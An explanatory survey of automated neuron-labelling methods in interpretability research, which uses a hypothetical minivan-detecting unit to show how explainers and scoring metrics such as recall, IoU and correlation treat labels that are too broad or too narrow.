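# Can automated methods explain neurons that tell similar categories apart?

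## What does it mean to explain a neuron, and what is a fine-grained one?

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. A neuron is one step in the chain, which combines numbers from earlier steps and passes on a single number. Programmers do not choose what each neuron computes. Training determines this by adjusting millions of numbers until the network as a whole does its task, so a network that sorts photographs well comes with no explanation of what its parts do. Interpretability researchers try to supply that explanation. Since about 2017, some have tried to do this automatically, with a program that attaches a short description such as "dog faces" to each neuron. In much of the recent work, that program is a language model. The descriptions are hard to check, especially when a neuron separates things that look alike. If a neuron separates minivans from station wagons, for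 example, the description "vehicles" sounds right but misses the distinction.

### Units, activations and top examples

Researchers also describe parts of networks other than single neurons, so the broader term *unit* is useful. A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per input, roughly as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines it. The number is the unit's *activation* for that input, and the unit *fires* when the number is high. In convolutional image networks, which slide small filters across a picture, the usual unit is a channel, the output of one filter over the whole picture. This output is a grid of numbers, one per position, so researchers commonly take the average or the maximum to get one number per image.

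To learn what a unit responds to, researchers run a large collection of inputs, the *probing set*, through the network and record the unit's activation on each. The inputs with the highest activations are the unit's *top-activating examples*, and a person looks for what they have in common. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) based an experiment on such examples. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, and had to pick which of two further images would activate it more.

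That study took more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people to cover 767 units, about 170 answers per unit, and it produced no written descriptions. The layer sizes that *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives for AlexNet, an early image classifier, add up to 1,376 channels. If all of them had text labels, a researcher could find every unit related to faces by searching for "face" instead of looking through image grids.

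*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes *Network Dissection* as perhaps the first method to produce such labels automatically for image networks. The method compared each unit with a fixed list of 1,197 concepts that people had marked in photographs, and named the unit after the concept whose marked areas best overlapped the areas where the unit fired. It could not correctly name a unit whose concept was missing from the list.

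People still have to check automatic labels, which costs money. Having three people judge one label against every image in a probing set would cost about $600 by the crowd-sourcing study's estimate, although careful sampling greatly reduces the cost.

### What an explanation has to do

In this field, an *explanation* is a short text that tells a reader which inputs make a unit fire. The part of the network up to the unit turns an input *x* into an activation *a*(*x*), and Oikarinen and colleagues say the explanation should approximate the function *x* → *a*(*x*) in a form a person can read. Someone who has only the text should be able to predict which inputs make the unit fire and which do not. An account of how the unit affects the network's output, such as which answer becomes more likely when a researcher raises the activation by hand, describes a different function and may need a different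 text.

Similarly, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) treats an explanation as good if the set of inputs it picks out matches the set that activates the neuron. By that standard, the wording matters little. "Minivans" and "people carriers" are equally good explanations if they pick out the same photographs, and a more elegant phrase that picks out other photographs is worse.

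Some units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input, so a short text can't name a single thing they respond to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite the neuron as much as possible, they got recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle look that cats and cars share. They guess that networks save neurons by spreading one feature over several neurons that mostly serve another purpose, which they call superposition. Mu and Andreas went through 128 units of a scene classifier by hand and judged 31 per cent of them polysemantic.

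Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations using a few active parts from a large set, in the hope that each part will stand for one thing. Each part, called an *SAE feature*, gives one number per input, so it is a unit like a neuron, and it also has no name at first. SAE features tend to fire on very few inputs because the training encourages it. The methods that label and check neurons also apply to SAE features, but a random sample of inputs may contain none on which a given feature fires.

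### Fine-grained units

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs used to train many image classifiers. Its standard training set has 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, some much more fine-grained than others. The official list, ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2*, has one entry for bookcases and one for umbrellas, but dozens for dog breeds. Ten entries are cars: ambulance, station wagon, taxi, convertible, jeep, limousine, minivan, Model T, racing car and sports car. Pickups, moving vans, police vans and recreational vehicles have their own entries. Some names even overlap, since "wagon" is a synonym for both station wagon and police van. A network that scores well on this list must tell similar classes apart, so some of its internal values must differ between a minivan and a station wagon.

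A *fine-grained unit* fires on one class but not on similar classes in the same broader category. Units that fit this definition, or appear to, can arise in quite different ways, which affects how sure anyone can be of the right label.

The easiest neurons to explain are those in a classifier's final layer. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 of them, one per class, and training raises the minivan neuron's activation on pictures labelled as minivans and lowers it on the rest. Because the right label is known in advance, Oikarinen and colleagues use these neurons to test ways of scoring explanations, though they warn that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. The label also describes only what the neuron was trained to detect, and a mediocre classifier's minivan neuron will probably activate fairly strongly on station wagons too.

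Hidden units, the ones in the layers between input and output, have no assigned class. A hidden unit with a higher average activation on minivans than on anything else is not necessarily a minivan detector. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on a large set of AlexNet units. The most selective units missed many images of their preferred class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. Two of the measures, one of them based on average activations, made units look more selective than they were. Units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had described as object detectors showed the same pattern, and the paper concludes that networks of this type do not learn any object detectors in their hidden layers.

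That conclusion may be too strong here, since a unit can draw a fine distinction without being a good detector of any one class. Mu and Andreas allowed explanations to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and 10 of the 128 units they inspected were explained as a concept with an exception, such as water or rivers that are not blue. For another unit, the best single word on their list was "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it fired on sports fields in general, except football fields. So some hidden units do seem to separate similar classes, though their boundaries are irregular and even the long formulas matched the activations only loosely. A simple class name for a hidden unit is doubtful until somebody has tested it on similar classes.

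Other units respond to a cue that merely tends to occur with the class. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a car neuron and traced its connections to the layers before it. It responds to wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. That is a sensible way to detect a car, but other things with wheels below and windows above would presumably activate it too. Similarly, a unit that responded to a long, high roofline would fire on most minivans and hardly any sports cars, so in ordinary photographs it would look like a minivan unit. The difference would show only in pictures that contain the class without the cue, such as a minivan photographed so close that the roof is out of the frame, or the cue without the class, such as a delivery van with the same outline. ImageNet happens to supply such pictures for some cues, because grille, car wheel and car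 mirror are separate classes, but it has no class for rooflines. Olah and colleagues remark that people in the field lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object", and that this confuses the argument over whether meaningful units exist.

### The minivan unit

A hypothetical unit makes the possible errors easier to state. It fires on minivans and on no other vehicle, and the probing set is ImageNet. Because the unit is invented, we can stipulate that "minivans" is the right explanation.

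Suppose that an automated method labels the unit "vehicles". This explanation is *too broad* because it also covers inputs on which the unit does not fire, including every sports car, pickup and fire engine in the collection. Even the narrower label "cars" would be much too broad. An average ImageNet class has about 1,200 training pictures, so ten classes of car contain about 12,000, and the unit fires on roughly a tenth of them. Yet all the unit's top-activating examples are vehicles, so someone who looked only at those would see nothing wrong with the label. A researcher who later searched the labels to find where the network tells minivans from station wagons would see "vehicles" and overlook the unit.

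The label "red minivans" would instead be *too narrow*. The unit does fire on red minivans, but it also fires on silver, white and blue ones, which the label leaves out. An explanation can also be both too broad and too narrow. For example, "red vehicles" includes fire engines and leaves out silver minivans. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a label for a polysemantic unit is too narrow if it names only one of the several things the unit fires on. They give simpler examples of both errors: "animals" is too broad for a neuron that fires only on dogs, and "black cat" is too narrow for one that fires on all cats.

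Whether a label is too broad depends partly on the probing set. If the only vehicles in the set were minivans, "vehicles" and "minivans" would apply to the same pictures, so no test on that set could distinguish the two labels.

It also depends on the cutoff for firing. Activations vary in degree. The curve-detecting neurons in *Zoom In* fire strongly on clean curves at the right angle and moderately on imperfect curves or curves slightly off that angle. Researchers therefore have to choose a cutoff, and they often count some top share of the inputs as the ones that fire a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues mention the top 5 per cent as an example. In a collection of ImageNet's size, that is 60,000 pictures, about fifty times the number of minivans. With that cutoff, the minivan unit would count as firing on many other things, with station wagons and moving vans very likely among the strongest,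 and "minivans" would be too narrow an explanation.

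## How do language models write an explanation of a neuron?

A language model labeling the minivan unit can base its label only on the material researchers give it. The unit's top-activating examples can't rule out the label "vehicles", but one photograph of a station wagon, marked with the unit's low activation, would. Such a photograph is a *hard negative*, an input that resembles those that activate the unit but does not activate it. Researchers have built very different *explainers* (the models or procedures that write the explanations), but few reliably receive hard negatives.

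### Text models: excerpts with the activations marked

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron produces one number per token, called its *activation*. The activation can depend on the preceding text as well as the token itself. The team gave GPT-4 text excerpts with one token per line, each followed by its activation. According to Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, these were the five excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of the neuron, which the team scored by having GPT-4 predict activations from the description alone.

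This gave GPT-4 some inputs on which the neuron was silent, because every token in an excerpt came with its number and a selective neuron does not fire on most tokens. But these were only the words that happened to be nearby. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". In the top excerpts, "stop" would always have a high number and follow "don't" or "won't", so the excerpts would not show whether the preceding word matters. A sentence about a bus stop, with a zero beside "stop", would show that "stop" alone is not enough. Such a sentence would reach the top five only if the same excerpt also contained "don't stop" or "won't stop".

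The OpenAI team ran into this problem early. The paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that explanations were overly broad. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, scores went up when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. This step can give the explainer real hard negatives, provided that GPT-4 comes up with the right counterexamples.

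Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) followed with Delphi, EleutherAI's pipeline for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 per cent of the features in each layer never fired on this text.

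For each remaining feature, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model) received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Every excerpt contained at least one token on which the feature fired. Markers set off these tokens, and their activation strengths were listed after the excerpt. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at about $200 per million features.

The choice of excerpts affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the excerpts that activated the feature most strongly, they often got concise, specific labels that didn't cover the rest of what the feature fired on. When they drew evenly from all levels of activation, the labels covered more but were sometimes too broad to mean much. In an earlier post, EleutherAI had also tried additions such as step-by-step reasoning and a list of the words that the feature makes more likely to come next. These did not improve scores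 significantly, and the explanations tended to become vaguer.

Delphi uses excerpts that don't activate the feature, but only after the explanation is written, when a second model scores it. EleutherAI suggested making explanations more precise by using texts that activate similar features, but left this for future work. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) replaced the single pass with a loop in which an agent proposes competing hypotheses about a feature and writes prompts to test them against each other. For the "stop" feature, a useful prompt would contain "stop" without a negation before it.

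### Image models: MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect

In image networks, pictures have to be put into words before anyone can summarise them. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) trained their own model to do this in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, and called the method MILAN. They represented each neuron by the 15 images that activated it most, with a mask over each image to show where the neuron had fired. They recruited people online to describe what the highlighted regions had in common, with three people for each of 20,000 neurons from seven networks. They then trained a small captioning model on those 60,000 descriptions.

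The captioner estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person who sees the set of image regions *E* would write the description *d*. The obvious next step is to take the most probable description. Hernandez and colleagues found that people's descriptions were often accurate but generic. One neuron in AlexNet responded specifically to text on screens, for instance, and the human description left that out. They therefore looked for the description with the highest *pointwise mutual information* with the regions:

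pmi(*d*; *E*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − log *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use the description *d*, regardless of the neuron. A second small model, trained on the text of the descriptions, estimates this probability. Subtracting its logarithm penalises phrases that people use for many different neurons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who looks at the minivan unit's 15 images would write "vehicles" with probability 0.3 and "minivans" with probability 0.1. Across all neurons, the probabilities are 0.05 for "vehicles" and 0.002 for "minivans". Plain captioning picks "vehicles" because it is the more probable description of these images. Mutual information picks "minivans" because that description is 0.1 / 0.002 = 50 times as probable for this unit as across all neurons, while "vehicles" is only 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 times as probable.

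In practice Hernandez and colleagues had to weaken the penalty, because the pure formula discouraged common words such as "the" and produced clumsy phrases. They multiplied the second term by a weight λ:

wpmi(*d*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

A λ of 1 gives the original formula and a λ of 0 gives plain captioning. MILAN uses 0.2. With the invented numbers, "vehicles" then scores higher again (−0.60 against −1.06 for "minivans"), and "minivans" would score higher only with a λ above about 0.34. MILAN also applies the formula only to 50 candidate captions to which the captioner already assigns a high probability, so a precise phrase that people rarely write may not be among them.

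Even at full strength, the penalty has little to do with hard negatives. It measures how often people use a phrase for other neurons, and a rare phrase can still be wrong. "Red minivans" is rarer than "minivans", so if most of the 15 images happened to show red ones, the formula would favour "red minivans", which is too narrow. MILAN does sometimes get a fine distinction right. One neuron in a scene classifier fires on grass near animals but not on grass without them, and MILAN labelled it "grass around animals". The 15 images presumably all showed animals, which suggested the phrase, but none showed grass without animals, which would have helped confirm it.

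*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, a method that combined three existing models and needed no training of its own. The method first added close-up crops of the most activating images to the probing set, so that a small detail could count as a separate image. BLIP, a captioning model, wrote one caption for each of the top images and crops. GPT-3.5 then read the captions and wrote five candidate descriptions of what they had in common.

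GPT-3.5 summarized BLIP's captions without receiving the pictures. If BLIP writes "a car parked on a street" for every minivan, no summary of those captions can show that the cars were minivans.

The last step, which MILAN did not have, was to test the five candidate labels. An image generator made ten pictures for each candidate, and Bai and colleagues ranked all 50 by how strongly they activated the unit. A candidate did well if its pictures ranked high and resembled the original top images. This test can include a hard negative by accident. If GPT-3.5 proposed both "minivans" and "station wagons" for a unit that responds to minivans, the pictures of station wagons would rank low, and "station wagons" would lose. But the ranking used only each candidate's five best pictures. If five of the ten pictures for "vehicles" showed minivans, the other five, which did not activate the unit, would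 be left out of the ranking and would count against the label only through the comparison with the original images.

Some researchers have deliberately included hard negatives, which are images similar to the top-activating ones but with low activation. Bai and colleagues mention FALCON, a 2023 method that looks for such images but produces only single words or sets of words.

### LINE: propose, test, revise

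Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidate labels only once, whereas *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) feeds the test results back to the language model so that it can propose better ones. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small by current standards and never receives an image. It works from a scoreboard of the labels already tried on the unit.

To fill the scoreboard, LINE runs 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network. It takes the names of the five classes with the highest average activation and adds five random class names for variety. An image generator then draws pictures for these ten labels, and LINE replaces the photograph scores with scores on the generated pictures so that it can compare them fairly with the scores of later labels.

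Each round has four steps:

1. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label. From "strawberry" and "cherry", for example, it might propose "red fruit".
2. The image generator draws five realistic photographs of the label, from varied angles and in varied light.
3. The network processes the five pictures, and LINE records the unit's activation on each.
4. The average of the five activations becomes the label's score and goes on the scoreboard.

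After ten rounds, the language model gets the three best labels and writes a general label that covers all three. LINE tests this label like the others and returns the highest-scoring label on the scoreboard. In one example, the initial labels for a unit included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". The summary step then proposed "table-based exercise", which scored lower.

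Zaigrajew and colleagues considered scores that compare a label's pictures with a reference set of other images. They chose the plain average because it needs no such set and because one of the alternatives often reached its maximum, where it could not separate good labels from better ones. The drawback for a fine-grained unit is that the average lowers the score of labels that are too broad but not of labels that are too narrow. If only one of five pictures for "vehicles" shows a minivan, the score is about a fifth of what "minivans" would get. But pictures of red minivans activate the unit as strongly as pictures of minivans in general, so "red minivans" gets the higher score if the unit responds even slightly more to red.

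The summary step is meant to counter overly specific labels. But the label it suggests must still score highest on the same average, and a more general label will usually include some pictures that activate the unit less.

Hard negatives do appear on the scoreboard, as labels with low scores. If "station wagon" is among the initial ten labels or the model proposes it later, the scoreboard shows its low score alongside the high score for "minivan". But LINE doesn't search for such pairs, because each new label is an attempt to raise the score. The result also depends on the initial labels. For one feature to do with graduation clothes, none of the ImageNet class names on the scoreboard were related, and the loop never found the concept.

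### Agents that run experiments

LINE repeats one fixed experiment. An agent can choose its own. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built MAIA around GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The agent writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the results go back to the agent, which revises its hypothesis and writes the next program. It has these tools:

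- It can call up the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most, and it often starts there.
- It can have an image generator draw pictures from a description.
- It can have an editing model change a picture, for example by putting antelope horns on a horse.
- It can run any picture through the network, which returns the unit's activation and highlights the region that caused it.
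- It can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier experiments, to describe a picture or to summarise what several have in common.
- It can log results for later use.

Rott Shaham and colleagues say that generated images let MAIA test a unit's sensitivity to "fine-grained differences in visual concepts", and explaining the minivan unit requires this kind of test. The agent might start from 15 images of minivans, then generate a minivan, a station wagon and a delivery van on the same street and compare the three activations. The station wagon and delivery van would serve as hard negatives. The agent could also edit a photograph to replace only the minivan with a station wagon, which would help rule out the possibility that the unit responds to suburban driveways.

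The agent chooses whether to test the nearest alternatives, and Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human supervision because it can show confirmation bias and draw conclusions from small samples. If its hypothesis is "vehicles", the agent may generate images of a truck, a bus and a bowl of fruit. If the unit then doesn't respond to the truck, the agent still has to recognize this as evidence against its hypothesis. The fresh copy of GPT-4V is meant to limit this bias, since it has no prior hypothesis.

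The image tools also make mistakes. The generator sometimes drew a flag when MAIA had asked for a flagpole without one, and the editing model sometimes changed the wrong object or failed to remove anything. The team therefore told MAIA to phrase edits positively, such as "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" instead of "remove the bowtie". When MAIA is testing a fine distinction, a bad picture is worse than none. If a supposed station wagon looks like a minivan, a unit that detects minivans will fire, and MAIA will wrongly conclude that it responds to station wagons.

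Other researchers have kept MAIA's design but changed the model it uses. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse earlier results. The version of MAIA in *AnyBottle* (2026) works with smaller models that researchers run on their own machines. It is instructed to run small experiments, with one to three generated or edited pictures at a time, and must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. That is enough pictures to compare a minivan with a station wagon, but a single badly drawn picture could easily distort the result.

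### Putting a feature into words from the inside

All the methods described so far infer what a unit responds to from its activations on particular inputs. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to describe an SAE feature using only the numbers that define it.

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes how strongly each feature fires. The decoder then rebuilds the layer's activations by adding up one fixed list of numbers per active feature, multiplied by the feature's activation. That list is the feature's *decoder direction*. SAEVerbalizer adds the direction to the language model's own internal state at one layer while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation:

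**h**′ = **h** + α *n* **v**

In this formula, **h** is the vector that represents a token of the prompt at that layer, and **v** is the decoder direction scaled to length one. The factor *n* is the average length of the vectors at that point in the prompt, which keeps the addition from being negligible or overwhelming, and α adjusts its strength. The later layers process the altered state, and the model writes an explanation. It gets no examples of texts that do or don't activate the feature.

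A language model does this unreliably without training for the task, so Meng and colleagues fine-tune the layers after the insertion point. They use 12,000 to 48,000 features per sparse autoencoder, each paired with an explanation from Neuronpedia, a public collection. These explanations are based on the texts that activate each feature most strongly. A filtering model keeps only explanations that are specific and consistently supported by the example texts, but Meng and colleagues don't mention any check against texts that don't activate the feature. If the Neuronpedia explanations are too broad, the fine-tuned model will presumably learn to write overly broad ones too. Meng and colleagues measure how often the model's output agrees with the Neuronpedia explanation, but they say that agreement does not establish correctness.

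The decoder direction may also be the wrong place to look for fine distinctions, because it determines what the feature contributes once it has fired, while the encoder determines when it fires, including how much evidence is enough. Two features for similar kinds of text could have similar decoder directions and differ mainly in where they stop firing. But the approach is new, and it was proposed mainly because it uses fewer resources and is less superficial than summarising examples, not as a way to make finer distinctions.

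### Methods that choose or compute the label

Several methods pick the label from a list or build it as a formula instead of writing free text. This makes it easier to define the best label.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers such that an image and a fitting text get similar lists. To label a unit, the method first computes the similarity between every image in the probing set and every word in a vocabulary, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It then records the unit's activation on every image and picks the word whose pattern of similarities best matches the pattern of activations. Labelling every unit in five layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, took four minutes.

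What counts as the best match makes a large difference. A standard measure of similarity over all images did poorly, probably because it gave too much weight to images that barely activated the unit. Oikarinen and Weng got the best results from a relative of MILAN's formula:

score(*t*) = log ∏ₓ [1 + *p*(*x* ∈ *B*) (*p*(*t* | *x*) − 1)] − λ log *p*(*t*)

The product runs over all images *x*. *B* is the set of images that activate the unit highly, *p*(*x* ∈ *B*) is the chance that an image belongs to it, and *p*(*t* | *x*) is how well the word *t* fits the image according to CLIP. If an image does not activate the unit, *p*(*x* ∈ *B*) is zero and the bracket equals 1 for every word. A station wagon that does not activate the unit therefore has no effect on the first term, so the label "vehicles" is not penalised there for covering it. Only the second term, which penalises generally common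 words, counts against an overly broad label. Oikarinen and Weng note that the method sometimes gives higher-level concepts than the unit warrants.

Mu and Andreas's method of compositional explanations treats silent inputs very differently. Like *Network Dissection*, it compares the areas people have marked with the areas where the unit fires, meaning where its activation is in its top 0.5 per cent. It scores a formula such as "cat OR dog" by *intersection over union*, which is the area that both fits the formula and fires the unit, divided by the area that does either or both. Areas that fit the formula but don't fire the unit therefore lower the score.

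Suppose we count whole pictures instead of areas, and the minivan unit fires on all 1,200 minivans and nothing else. The label "minivans" scores 1,200 / 1,200 = 1. "Cars" covers all ten classes, about 12,000 pictures, and scores 1,200 / 12,000 = 0.1. If a tenth of the minivans are red, "red minivans" scores 120 / 1,200 = 0.1. The score is therefore lower for labels that are too narrow as well as for labels that are too broad, and every station wagon in the collection counts as a hard negative without anyone having to look for it.

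The search for a good formula starts with single concepts. It extends the best ones with AND, OR or NOT and another concept, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats this until the formulas contain ten concepts. For the sports-field unit whose best single label was "bullring", the score rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. The search can still use only concepts that people have marked in the images, 1,105 in this case. For a text model, Mu and Andreas instead used parts of speech and the 2,000 most common words, plus an operator that adds a word's five closest neighbours in meaning.

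Intersection over union depends on the cutoff for firing. In *Linear Explanations*, Oikarinen and Weng need no cutoff, because they predict the activation itself as a weighted sum of concepts:

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁ P(dog | *x*) + *w*₂ P(pet | *x*)

P(dog | *x*) is the probability that image *x* contains a dog, and the weights set how much each concept adds to the prediction. If *w*₁ is 3 and *w*₂ is 1, a photograph that certainly shows a pet dog gets a prediction of 4, and one of a cat on a sofa gets about 1. If a final-layer minivan neuron also responds somewhat to station wagons, "5 × minivan + 2 × station wagon" would describe it better than either word alone.

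The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. The team calibrated SigLIP on ImageNet photographs labelled with both their classes and broader categories, so that a picture of a minivan should also count as a vehicle. The method then fits weights to predict the unit's activations with the smallest squared error while keeping most weights at or near zero. A search adds one concept at a time, starting from those with the largest weights, and stops at ten, or earlier if another would barely help.

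The fit uses all the training images, including those that don't activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng chose this because the images that activate a unit most account for very little of its effect on the network's predictions. In ResNet-50, the top 15 of 50,000 images, the number that MILAN uses, accounted for an average of only 0.26 per cent of that effect. For the minivan unit, a large weight on "vehicle" would lead the model to predict high activations for thousands of sports cars and trucks, and fitting would reduce the weight to correct the error. Weights can also be negative, so if "minivan" is missing from the list, the explanation can be "vehicle" minus several other kinds of vehicle.

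*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) brings some of this structure to language models. It describes SAE features in a small formal language instead of ordinary sentences, because free descriptions can be vague and inconsistent.

The table compares the ten main methods. A method counts as testing its own label if it tries the label on more inputs before finalizing it.

| Method | Network | What it works from | Hard negatives | Vocabulary | Tests its own label |
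|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 explainer (2023) | Text | Five top excerpts with a number for every token | Nearby tokens by chance, or counterexamples if it revises | Free | Only if it revises |
| Delphi (2024) | Text | 40 excerpts that fire the feature, with the tokens marked | Nearby tokens by chance | Free | No |
| MILAN (2022) | Image | 15 top images with masks | No | Free, learned from human descriptions | No |
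| Describe-and-Dissect (2024) | Image | Captions of top images and crops | By chance, in pictures of rival candidates | Free | Yes, on ten generated pictures per candidate |
| LINE (2026) | Image | Labels already tried, with their scores | By chance, as labels with low scores | Free, starting from ImageNet class names | Yes, on five generated pictures per label |
| MAIA (2024) | Image | 15 top images and its own experiments | If the agent creates them | Free | Yes, if the agent chooses to |
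| SAEVerbalizer (2026) | Text | The feature's decoder direction | No | Free | No |
| CLIP-Dissect (2022) | Image | Activations and word similarities for all images | In the data, but with no effect on the main term | Fixed list | No |
| Compositional explanations (2020) | Image and text | Activations and human labels for the whole probing set | Yes, if the set contains them | Fixed list, combined with AND, OR and NOT | No, but fits the whole set |
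| Linear Explanations (2024) | Image | Activations and concept probabilities for the training images | Yes, if the set contains them | Fixed list, up to ten weighted concepts | No, but fits all the training images |

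## How is an explanation scored, and which errors does a score miss?

Suppose one method labels the minivan unit "minivans" and another labels it "vehicles". Researchers score each label by comparing the unit's activations on a set of inputs with a *judge's* verdicts on which of those inputs fit the label. The judge may be a person, a model or an existing set of image labels. Judges do confuse similar classes, but even with a perfect judge, a score can fail to separate "minivans" from "vehicles" because of the formula or the choice of inputs.

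### One form for all the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues went through 19 published ways of evaluating explanations and found that they share one form, which they call NeuronEval. For a probing set of *n* inputs, the unit's activations make up one list of numbers, **a**. The judge's verdicts make up another, the *concept vector* **c**, in which entry *cᵢ* is the probability that input *xᵢ* fits the explanation. A judge with no doubts gives only ones and zeros. The score is a function of the two lists:

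score = *s*(**a**, **c**)

Evaluations differ in this function (the *metric*), in the source of **c**, in the probing set, and in whether one entry represents a whole image, a pixel or a token. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend scoring an explanation on inputs the explainer did not receive, to avoid overfitting.

Take a probing set of 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, and a judge who makes no mistakes. The minivan unit fires on the 50 minivans and on nothing else. The set contains 1,000 vehicles in all, so the label "vehicles" gives these counts:

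| | Fits "vehicles" | Does not fit "vehicles" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 50 (true positives, TP) | 0 (false negatives, FN) |
| Unit does not fire | 950 (false positives, FP) | 49,000 (true negatives, TN) |

The explanation counts as the prediction and the unit's behaviour as the truth. *Recall* is therefore the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the explanation, and *precision* is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit. Some papers treat the unit as the prediction instead, which swaps the two terms. Oikarinen and colleagues mention an early human study that uses "precision" for what they call recall.

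For the opposite error, imagine a second unit that fires on four classes of van, 200 images in all, and suppose a method labels it "minivans". Now TP is 50, FN is 150, FP is 0 and TN is 49,800. The common metrics give these two wrong labels very different scores, although the right label would get 1 on all of them:

| Metric | Formula | "Vehicles" for the minivan unit (too broad) | "Minivans" for the four-van unit (too narrow) |
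|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.05 | 1 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.095 | 0.40 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / *n* | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Correlation | below | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Correlation needs no cutoff for firing, because it works on the activations themselves:

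*r* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*aᵢ* − μₐ)(*cᵢ* − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here μ is the average of a list and σ is its standard deviation. When both lists contain only ones and zeros and the unit fires rarely, *r* is very close to √(precision × recall), so false positives and false negatives both lower it. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, behaves similarly. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, since F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU).

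Accuracy is useless for scoring explanations of a unit this selective. Nearly all the images show things like bookcases and umbrellas, which neither activate the unit nor fit the label, and each counts as a success. The label "bananas" would get an accuracy of 99.8 per cent for the minivan unit, higher than "vehicles", because it would be wrong on only 50 images of bananas and 50 of minivans.

### People checking the top examples

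In what is probably the most common evaluation, people look at the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the label describes them. The score is the share of those images that the label fits, so it measures only recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. Raters would have to give "vehicles", and even "objects", a perfect score as a label for the minivan unit.

This practice is common mainly because it requires few judgments. Measuring recall requires judging only the images on which the unit fires, perhaps a few dozen per unit. Measuring precision requires finding the images that fit the label, which means judging a large part of the probing set, where most images are unrelated to the label.

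Some evaluations ask raters about a whole group of top images at once, which leaves the same gap. Comparing an automatic label with one a person wrote after looking at the top images, as Hernandez and colleagues did for MILAN, leaves it too. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object that this comparison tests agreement with the most activating images rather than with what the neuron does. If the person wrote "vehicles", the label "vehicles" would get a perfect score and "minivans" might score lower.

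### Simulation

OpenAI's team scored GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons without human raters. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), GPT-4 then acted as a *simulator*, using only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The team also had a more demanding method, *ablation scoring*, which replaces the neuron's real activations in GPT-2 with the simulated ones. It measures how much the model's output changes, compared with the change when the neuron is held at its average value. This takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

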